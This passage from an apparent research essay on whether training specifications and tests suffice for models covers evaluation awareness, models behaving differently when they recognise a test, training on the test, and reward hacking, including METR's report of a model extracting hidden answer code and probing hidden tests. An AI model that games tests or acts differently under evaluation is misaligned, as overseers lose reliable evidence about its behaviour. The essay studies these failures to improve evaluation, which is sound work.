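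The grader also has to notice the failures. If the grader catches only one missing exception in ten, the true failure rate could still be 1% even after 3,000 summaries with no reported failures.

### One model or the whole specification

All these trials test a single trained model. A specification's adequacy depends on how often training produces an acceptable model, so measuring it requires training repeatedly. If one run in ten produces a bad model, a developer needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one (0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05). If a fault affects one run in a hundred, the developer needs 299 runs for the same chance. The developer also has to test every resulting model thoroughly enough to recognise the fault.

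Someone who plans to train once, test the model and deploy it can skip most of the repeated training runs. Even if the specification produces a bad model half the time, a good test would let them discard it and train again. The number of runs matters when they plan to retrain every month on new summaries, because each retraining could produce a bad model and last month's test results apply only to last month's model.

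### When a short test is enough

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) show in *Value Alignment Verification* that, under strong assumptions, a test can cover cases that nobody tried. They want something like a driving test, a short set of questions that a person could ask any robot. They call a robot aligned with a person if, from every possible situation, its behaviour earns as much reward as the best possible behaviour, measured by the person's reward function. An approximate version allows a shortfall of up to ε.

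The main result assumes that the robot is rational, meaning that it always acts to maximise some reward function, and that its reward and the person's are both weighted sums of the same known features. The robot's weights are then the only unknown. They don't have to equal the person's weights, because many different rewards lead to the same behaviour. For every situation, every best action a and every worse action b, they only have to satisfy

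w′ · (Φ(a) − Φ(b)) > 0

Here w′ is the list of the robot's weights, and Φ(a) is the amount of each feature that results if the robot takes action a and then behaves as the person would want. Future amounts count for slightly less. The inequality has to be strict because a robot indifferent between a and b might choose b. Most of these conditions follow from a few others, so the test only has to check those few.

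In one example, a robot moves across an island. Its reward is +50 for reaching the goal, -1 for each ordinary square and -50 for each water square. Two questions are enough to check any robot that meets the assumptions. The first checks whether it prefers going to the goal over crossing more ordinary squares, and the second whether it prefers crossing ordinary squares over water.

The summariser gives a similar result. Suppose a model scores each summary as w₁ × faithfulness + w₂ × brevity, where faithfulness is 0 or 1 and brevity runs from 0 for the longest allowed summary to 1 for the shortest.

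| Question | The model chooses the faithful summary if |
|---|---|
| Longest faithful summary or shortest unfaithful one? | w₁ > w₂ |
| Shortest faithful summary or longest unfaithful one? | w₁ > −w₂ |

Because the reward is a weighted sum, a model that chooses the faithful summary in both extreme cases must give faithfulness more weight than brevity, whether it rewards short summaries or long ones. Brevity never differs by more than 1, so the model will also prefer the faithful summary in every other pair, including pairs of contract summaries.

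Suppose the model also gives weight to copied phrases, with weights of 1 for copying, 0.1 for faithfulness and 0 for brevity. If the two summaries in each test question have equal copying scores, the model passes. But it will choose an unfaithful summary over a faithful one whenever the unfaithful summary's copying score is more than 0.1 higher. The guarantee fails because the test didn't vary copying, a feature that the model uses.

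Brown and colleagues call the shared features their biggest assumption. They defend it by saying that the features can be as complicated as necessary, that a neural network could learn them, and that robots can sometimes detect when their own features don't explain what a person tells them. For the summariser, though, the assumption requires a person to know every shortcut in advance, and that person could have excluded the shortcuts in the specification.

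Whether a test can give an exact answer also depends on the kind of question. Asking for the robot's weights, rewards, estimates of future reward or preferences between two courses of action can give one, but watching what it does can't, because the robot might act differently the next time it is in the same situation. Most tests of language models rely on watching what the model does. Asking a model for its preferences is easy, but it would help only if the answers matched its behavior, and the ship-crew model described earlier kept endorsing its charter after it had largely stopped following it.

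In a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues built tests automatically from the preferences of a simulated person. The best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one of them needed only six of the 100 questions the simulated person had answered. A test built from real people's preferences in a pilot study was 72% accurate. The theory therefore seems most useful for explaining how a short test can work. The assumptions rule out almost every possible behaviour before the first question, so the questions only have to deal with the rest.

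### Predicting side effects before training

Each of these checks comes after at least one training run. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried to predict in advance how training a model to follow one value would change its behaviour on others. In one study they cite, training models to be more empathetic also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

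One study took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained models separately on 49 of them, using four base models and two training methods. It tested every model on all 66 values, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. If training raises the rate at which a model follows a value from 60% to 80%, it closes half of the gap to 100% and scores 0.5. If the rate falls, the score is negative.

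To predict side effects, Liu and colleagues represented each value as a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were. When the numbers came from written descriptions of the values, similarity had a rank correlation of 0.05 with the measured side effects, which is almost useless. The best methods reached 0.45. One of these used the difference in a model's internal activity between responses that express a value and responses that oppose it. Part of the gain came from using behaviour, since lists derived from the text of sample responses predicted much better than lists the same software derived from descriptions.

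Similarity is the same in both directions, but training on honesty may affect caution more than training on caution affects honesty. Liu and colleagues estimate that this asymmetry limits the correlation of any symmetric measure to 0.89. A correlation of 0.45 is about half that limit and accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in the ranking of side effects.

The 0.05 may be the more useful number for someone who writes principles. Two principles that sound closely related can be barely related in training, so reading a document is a poor way to predict its side effects. The 0.45 is good enough for choosing which side effects to test first, but not for skipping the tests.

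Liu and colleagues also trained one model on each of 64 sets of six values. They measured how often each model kept following its values after they inserted a message that violated those values into the conversation. Models did so more often when the values in their set had more similar internal representations, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the written descriptions again predicted little, and its correlation of 0.12 could be due to chance.

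Ordinary benchmark scores are much easier to predict. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicts them from 14 properties of the dataset and 10 measurements from the first 100 steps of training. On 370 held-out fine-tuning runs, its prediction was within three percentage points of the final score 95.1% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the method uses measurements from the start of the run. It also predicts an average over a fixed set of general-knowledge questions, and two summarisers with the same average score can still follow different rules on contracts.

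### Training on the test

When a model fails a check, developers may be tempted to train it on similar cases. Kutasov and colleagues did this deliberately, using dilemmas similar to those in their test. The model then misbehaved much less on the test, but no less on separate automated audits covering other situations. They warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer. Training on the advice conversations, which were quite unlike the test, produced the best overall result on an older version of Anthropic's broader audit.

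If 95% of acceptable models and 20% of unacceptable ones pass a test, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is acceptable by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. If developers then train on similar cases until 99% of each kind pass, a pass multiplies the odds by 1, so the test no longer provides any evidence of whether a model is acceptable, even though scores have improved.

Developers can make a test less reliable by using it repeatedly, even if they never train on it. If each unacceptable model has a 20% chance of passing, a developer who tests ten of them and keeps any that passes has an 89% chance of keeping at least one.

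Kutasov and colleagues now try to keep some tests out of training and make them different in kind from the training data. The person with the summariser could train it on leases to stop it leaving out exceptions, then test it on insurance policies. If that test reveals a new fault and the person trains it on insurance policies too, they need a third type of contract for the next test.

Even general knowledge about testing can affect scores. *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (2026) reports that three families of models scored safer on safety benchmarks after fine-tuning on about 106 million tokens of documents that only described the typical features of evaluations.

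### Models that recognise a test

A test is a poor guide to deployment if the model can tell the two apart and behaves differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell them apart. They showed twelve models 746 conversations, some from tests and some real, and asked them several questions about where each conversation came from. Their measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test conversation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest.

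These numbers depend on the method. Every model rated real conversations as more genuine when Claude models had written them, and which model wrote a conversation explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings. Other work supports the general trend, however. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, examined the internal activity of fifteen models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that the ability grows steadily with size.

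It is less clear whether models act on this ability. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. But *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* reports large effects from telling a model that safety researchers are about to review its response. Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests, while a large Qwen model became 22 points more likely to refuse them. On the prompts used for this comparison, neither model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning.

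The two findings are compatible if what a model writes about being tested is a poor indicator of what influences it. A developer then can't solve the problem by discarding the conversations in which the model mentions a test. The opposite effects in the two models also rule out a standard correction, since a test can make a model look better or worse than it is. Li and colleagues suggest that a model might misbehave because it has detected that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

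*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside organisation declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

More realistic tests would help only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that many serious risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives these models. A model given such a task could reasonably suspect that it was being tested, however realistic the details were.

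Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a limit on how much test recognition can distort a result:

V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R))

V is the largest possible difference between testing and deployment in how often the model does any particular thing. I(Z; R) is how much information, in nats, the model's observations Z carry about R, which is whether it is in a test, assuming tests and real use are equally likely. One nat is about 1.44 bits. If the observations let the model guess correctly whether it is in a test 60% of the time, they carry 0.02 nats, and its behaviour can differ by at most 20 percentage points. If it could guess correctly 90% of the time, the limit would be 86 points, which rules out very little.

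The formula covers everything the model can observe, including the document's subject and layout, so under it an unrepresentative test and a recognisable test are the same problem. For the summariser, the same fairly easy remedy works for both. The person can run contracts the publisher has actually received through the production software with the usual instructions, and evaluate the summaries only afterwards.

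### Examining the model's internals

Checks on a model's internal activity don't depend entirely on how it behaves during a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then made it behave during a test as it did with real users by adjusting its internal activity. Li and colleagues list several other studies in which weakening or removing the internal signs of test recognition changed safety-related behaviour.

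As an extra check, a developer could run the same test with and without the adjustment. If the results differed, the developer would have reason to distrust the unadjusted ones. If the results were the same, the model might not react to tests, or the adjustment might have missed the relevant activity. Hua and colleagues knew what to look for because they had trained it into the model.

Finding the right activity in an ordinary model is harder. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that a simple classifier applied to internal activity could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with a score above 0.7 at the best layer (a network processes its input in a series of layers). But *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* found that in two model families the best layer shifted from late in small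 models to early in large ones. A developer who tuned an audit on a small model could therefore check the wrong layers in a larger one.

A classifier used to check the summariser can also learn the wrong rule. Suppose the person labels 1,000 news summaries and uses them to train a classifier on the summariser's internal activity, to detect summaries that the model represents as incomplete. The labels are the classifier's specification, and if most of the incomplete summaries are short, it may learn to detect shortness. The person would have to run conflict tests on the classifier, as they did on the summariser. Santos-Grueiro likewise considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature corresponds to robustly good behaviour and not to a superficial rule. All these checks also require access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack.

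### The circularity objection

For any finite check, some bad solution will pass, because test cases are only more examples and the earlier counting argument still applies. Trusting a pass therefore means assuming that training doesn't tend to produce such solutions. But that is an assumption about the learner's inductive bias, and the purpose of the check was to find out whether that bias was suitable.

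Santos-Grueiro proves a version of this for models that can react to signs of a test. If two possible models behave the same in every situation the evaluator sees but differ elsewhere, no test of behaviour in those situations can tell them apart. In one example, an agent has to get past lava in 1,000 test layouts that all have guardrails, but half the layouts in deployment have none. An agent that avoids lava everywhere would pass the test, but so would one that needs the guardrails to find its way and one that takes a risky shortcut whenever they are missing. Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small language model to comply perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and less reliably when the same signal was implicit, which shows that ordinary training can produce a model that reacts to signs of a test.

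Großmann cites further results of this kind, including Agarwal's proof that finite observations can't in general certify alignment over an unlimited range of inputs. Großmann accepts that these worst-case results don't rule out success in restricted settings, but argues that anyone who wants a general guarantee has to consider the worst case.

The objection is correct that a check can't guarantee an acceptable solution, but adequacy doesn't require a guarantee. A check is useful if it makes unacceptable solutions less likely. Santos-Grueiro proves that two models can be indistinguishable, but not that training is equally likely to produce either, and mentions that inductive biases could determine behaviour outside the test.

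Several independent checks can together change the odds a lot. Suppose a person with three such checks thinks a new summariser has a 50% chance of being acceptable. As before, an acceptable model passes each check with probability 95%, and an unacceptable one with probability 20%.

| Result | Odds that the model is acceptable | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Passes one check | 4.75 to 1 | 83% |
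| Passes three independent checks | 107 to 1 | 99% |
| Passes three checks with a shared blind spot | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Passes three checks that always agree | 4.75 to 1 | 83% |

Checks are independent here if an unacceptable model that passes one is no more likely than other unacceptable models to pass the next. In the row with the blind spot, 5% of unacceptable models pass every check, perhaps because they recognise tests. The rest pass often enough that the pass rate per check among all unacceptable models is still 20%. Adding more checks with the same blind spot could not raise the odds above 20 to 1.

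The 20% and the starting odds are themselves assumptions about the learner, and the starting odds matter. If only one model in 101 were acceptable, passing three independent checks would leave the probability at 52%. But the person can partly measure the 20% by training twenty summarisers on the hurried judge's comparisons, which reward brevity, and counting how many pass each check and how many pass all three. They would still have to assume that natural faults are about as easy to detect as planted ones. This is a much weaker assumption than that the specification is adequate, and later experience can provide evidence against it.

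Mingard and colleagues found strong preferences in small networks. This gives some reason to think that contrived solutions are rare, but little reassurance about contracts.

The calculation also shows which check to add next. A fourth check with the same blind spot as the first three would leave the odds at about 16 to 1. A fourth check that caught 80% of the unacceptable models, including 80% of those in the blind spot, would raise them to 76 to 1. If the first three checks were sets of test contracts that a model could recognise as tests, the fourth could be an examination of the model's internals or a reading of summaries from the publisher's ordinary work.

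## Whether adequacy carries over to a different learner

The publisher will eventually replace its summariser, even if it passes every check, and will probably train the new model on the same comparisons. Suppose those comparisons rule out the old learner's two heavily weighted shortcuts, brevity and copied phrases. The new learner gives a weight of 0.20 to "prefer the summary that sounds most certain" and 0.05 to "prefer faithful". If no comparison separates certainty from faithfulness, a learner that samples rules by weight will learn the certainty rule four times as often as the intended one. The same comparisons that were adequate for the old learner are therefore inadequate for the new one.

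### The same fine-tuning on 278 pretrained models

The BERT experiments described earlier showed that a pretraining seed can still matter after fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) measured this effect on many more models and looked for its cause. They built an artificial world of 5,175 cities and wrote training text about relations between them, such as distances. The text never gave a city's coordinates, so a model had to infer the map from these relations. They pretrained 278 copies of a small network, changing only the seed, which set the initial weights and the order of the data.

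They then fine-tuned every copy on a new task, giving the angle between a line joining two cities and a line joining two others. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. For the test, they mixed cities from both groups and counted answers within 10 degrees as correct.

The models' final pretraining losses (a measure of prediction error) all lay within a 5% band, but their accuracy on mixed cities ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Always giving the most common angle would score 0.10. Yang and Park counted a model as generalising only if it scored above 0.205, and 216 of the 278 did not, while 15 reached 0.30.

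The usual measurements were little help in finding those fifteen. Only two were among the 27 models with the lowest loss. The median model scored 0.89 on new examples of the kind used in fine-tuning, so most of the models that failed still scored well there. If someone had tested one of the fifteen, approved the fine-tuning data and then switched to another of the 278 at random, they would have had about a one in twenty chance of getting a second good model.

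Changing the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than changing the pretraining seed. Among 43 randomly chosen models, each fine-tuned ten times, the pretraining seed accounted for 73.6% of the variation in the results. The figure was 89.9% for seven models that Yang and Park had picked to span the range. Neither the initial weights nor the data order alone explained a good result. When Yang and Park swapped these between ten models, the best model's initial weights averaged only 0.15 with the other data orders, and its data order averaged 0.18 with the other initial weights.

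### Copying a representation from one model to another

Yang and Park suspected that the models differed in their representations, the patterns of internal activity that stand for each city. To test this, they added each city's true coordinates to a model's internal activity throughout training. Accuracy on mixed cities rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates between cities, accuracy stayed at 0.17, so the improvement depended on the correct layout.

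They also trained two poor models to match a good model's internal activity on ordinary pretraining text, and kept the matching going during fine-tuning. The two models then scored 0.28 and 0.27. Training them to match the good model's outputs instead left them at about 0.07. The poor models already agreed with the good one on the most likely next token 81% of the time, and matching outputs raised that to 83–84%. So even if two models give similar outputs before fine-tuning, a publisher can't conclude that they will learn the same thing from its comparisons.

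Adding examples, the normal remedy for underspecification, may not help if the gap is in pretraining. Yang and Park pretrained some models on text that never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere, and these models formed two separate maps. Fine-tuning on the missing relations didn't join the maps, and accuracy on the angle task stayed at 0.11. But copying in the representation of a model with a single map raised accuracy well above chance.

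These results are better evidence about whether a learner can extend a specification to new cases than about which intention it adopts. Most of the failing models did little better than guessing, whereas a summariser that learns "prefer short" has found a rule that works on most of its data. The world was also artificial, and the networks were tiny.

Yang and Park repeated part of the work using Pythia, a family of public language models with ten pretraining seeds at each size. They fine-tuned the models on statements giving an invented person's city and that city's country, then asked for the person's country. Accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 with 160 million parameters and from 0.30 to 0.54 with 410 million. These differences are real but far smaller than sevenfold. Copying a good model's representation raised the weakest small model's accuracy from 0.22 to 0.40, while holding that model's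 own representation steady raised it only to 0.26. Nobody knows whether the effect is as strong in models hundreds of times larger, and Yang and Park couldn't identify the property that makes a representation good.

### Checkpoints from a single pretraining run

A developer can get a different learner just by stopping pretraining at another point. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested checkpoints, copies of a model saved during pretraining. One type of prompt lists arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, then one whose answer breaks the sequence. OLMo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, solved the last problem in 81% of these prompts after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, in none after 2.19 trillion and in 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on common benchmarks stayed stable throughout.

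These swings also affected fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues trained different checkpoints on the same insecure code, then measured how much probability each gave to misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Fine-tuning raised this probability for some checkpoints and lowered it slightly for others, and the direction changed repeatedly over the course of pretraining. The test used fixed answer choices, so its results aren't comparable with the rates of misaligned free-form answers in the earlier studies.

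In another experiment, Wen and colleagues gave two checkpoints the same post-training, with 49,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 about safety. They then attacked each one by writing the opening of a harmful answer for the model to continue. The checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens scored 53% for robustness, and the one from 4.9 trillion scored 21%. This gap probably overstates the risk of swapping one checkpoint for another at random, because these two were picked for their high and low scores on prompts like the arithmetic one. But it also suggests that such prompts, which take little compute to run, can help a developer choose between checkpoints.

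### Stronger learners and flawed rewards

The most common replacement is a more capable model. Krakovna and colleagues warned that better algorithms need better specifications, and Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found some experimental support for this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents of different sizes on nine flawed rewards. With five of the rewards, more capable agents scored lower on the true reward. With four of those five, the drop was abrupt, because agents above a certain size switched to a different kind of behaviour.

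One flawed reward was meant to shorten journeys where cars join a motorway, but it measured average speed. Suppose twenty cars travel at 30 metres per second, and letting one more car join slows all twenty-one to 28. If that car stops on the slip road instead, the average is 20 × 30/21, or 28.6, so the reward rises even though the passengers in the stopped car never arrive. Smaller networks trained on this reward let the car join and larger ones stopped it, so tests on the smaller networks would have given little warning of the problem.

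The opposite happened in a flying game where the flawed reward was for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Larger agents flew better and survived longer, so they scored more points in the actual game. Flying well helped with both the flawed reward and the intended goal.

Those agents started from random weights and knew nothing about what the designers might have meant. Current language models know much more, but they still exploit gaps in task specifications. In June, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about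 the hidden tests. The estimate depends on how METR scores such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | |

The three rows would be the same for a model that never cheated, but for this one they differ by a factor of more than twenty. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. It detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. A result from one model doesn't show that capability causes cheating, and METR believes the prompts and the wording of the tasks also influence the rate.

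The kind of training may matter more than general ability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The survey presents this as suggestive evidence from one model family and does not infer a general effect of scale from comparisons between models. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), some models trained with the same reinforcement learning setup learned to exploit the reward and others didn't.

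Task difficulty complicates the comparison further. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tested five current models on text games, most models exploited loopholes more often as the games got harder. But the models in *Countdown-Code* did so less often on a harder set of programming problems, apparently because the exploits were also harder to carry out. Both results make sense if a model's choice depends on how hard the honest solution is compared with the exploit. People usually adopt a stronger model to do harder tasks, and it may exploit loopholes on those even if it behaves well on the old ones.

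A publisher might also replace the reward model, and a larger one isn't necessarily better. *HARVE* (2026) compared eight reward models on pairs containing a good response and one altered to exploit the scoring. The models scored the good response higher in 68% to 84% of pairs on average. The largest, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of alteration. When the alteration removed cautious wording, one model scored the good response higher in only 21% of pairs. That weakness would matter for contracts, where "may" and "must" mean different things.

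### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

People often adapt a specification to their learner without noticing. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. This process selects rewards that work with the algorithm the designer is using. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit if some other reward does worse with that algorithm but better across a wider range of algorithms and settings.

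Booth and colleagues studied this in a small game where an agent should be hungry for as few of 200 steps as possible. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Each reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents avoided hunger. They then changed only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

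Changing the algorithm also changed the ranking of 107 rewards written by experts. Only one pair of algorithms, PPO and A2C, showed more than weak agreement, with a correlation of 0.25. One reward worked very well with the DDQN algorithm and very poorly with A2C. In thirty further runs, its average score was about 139,000 with DDQN and 15,000 with A2C.

Thirty experts also designed rewards for the game. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in at least the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a broad definition of overfitting, because the submitted reward has to do worse with only one algorithm to count. Just over half of the thirty experts submitted rewards that were wrong in some layouts, such as one that made it best to stay at the water and drink forever, and changing the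 algorithm would not fix these errors.

The plainest reward gives 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise. It ranked first among the 107 rewards for both PPO and A2C, and all the available algorithms could learn from it, yet 97% of the experts added something to it. These results come from one small game, and in harder tasks a plain reward may come too rarely for an agent to learn from. Still, they are some reason to include the plain version when comparing rewards for a new algorithm.

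Prompts and rubrics can become overfit in the same way. An old summariser told "Never use more than three sentences" might stop rambling but still squeeze in the exceptions. A new model that follows instructions more strictly might leave the exceptions out to keep to three sentences.

### What stays similar across models

Stronger models can be better at working out what a specification means, so a change of learner can help the person who wrote it. In *SpecBench* (2026), coding agents wrote programs from a written specification and a set of visible tests. Weak and strong models both passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on hidden tests of the whole program. The gap between visible and hidden test scores shrank as general ability rose, though even the strongest models had one. The paper's explanation is that better models infer the design that the specification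 and tests imply. Part of the trend may be because weak models can't build the whole program, even if they infer the design correctly.

A better specification can also help a stronger learner more than a weaker one. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models gained more from an improved reward on questions about images. Even the best combination, a 32-billion-parameter model with the improved reward and clean data, exploited the reward at a rate of 11.9%.

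Different models also appear to organise values similarly. Liu and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, measured how similar each pair of 66 values was in a model's internal activity, for eight combinations of base model and training method. The base models were two sizes each of Olmo and Qwen. The correlation between combinations averaged 0.84 and never fell below 0.75. If honesty is close to transparency and far from playfulness in one of these models, it probably is in the others too.

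This similarity partly extends to behaviour. Liu and colleagues sorted 266 values into four groups using the internal activity of one Olmo model. In all eight combinations, including the four with Qwen, these groups matched the measured effects of training better than two existing classifications did, although in one the difference was negligible.

Two models can agree about which values are alike and still differ in how often they follow them. When honesty and politeness conflict, one model might choose honesty 90% of the time and the other 60%. Similarities between values are also only a rough guide to the side effects of training. A side effect in one model is therefore a good reason to test the next model for it, but the test is worth running even if the first model didn't show it.

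### Which checks to repeat

The checks worth repeating depend on which part of the learner has changed.

| Change | Check to repeat |
|---|---|
| Only the fine-tuning seed | The final test of the trained model |
| Base model, pretraining seed or checkpoint | Conflict tests for the learner's defaults, then the stress tests |
| More reinforcement learning, or more candidates for each output | A reading of the highest-scoring outputs |
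| Training algorithm or its settings | A comparison of the current reward with simpler ones |
| Reward model or grader | Its verdicts on pairs with known errors |
| Harder or different texts | Stress tests built from those texts |

A new base model needs the most work, because the list of likely shortcuts may be out of date. The old conflict tests cover brevity and copied phrases but not certainty, so someone has to read the new model's output for oddities before building more tests. Measuring the model before fine-tuning may eventually show where to look first. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) found that models generalised much better after fine-tuning on facts that a simple classifier could already read from their internal activity, but it tested factual relations and not intentions.

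A person who switches models doesn't have to start again, because their answers about what they want, such as how to summarise a contract with twelve exceptions, don't depend on the model. They can also reuse contracts whose exceptions they already know as tests, provided nobody has trained a model on them. If they keep the lines that state what they want separate from those that correct one model's tendencies, they can try the new model without the corrections.

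A publisher that uses a model through a provider may not notice that the model has changed. To check, it could rerun the same thirty contracts every month. If a new version drops an exception in one contract in ten, there is about a 96% chance that at least one of the thirty will show the failure, but the chance falls to 45% if the new version does this in only one contract in fifty.
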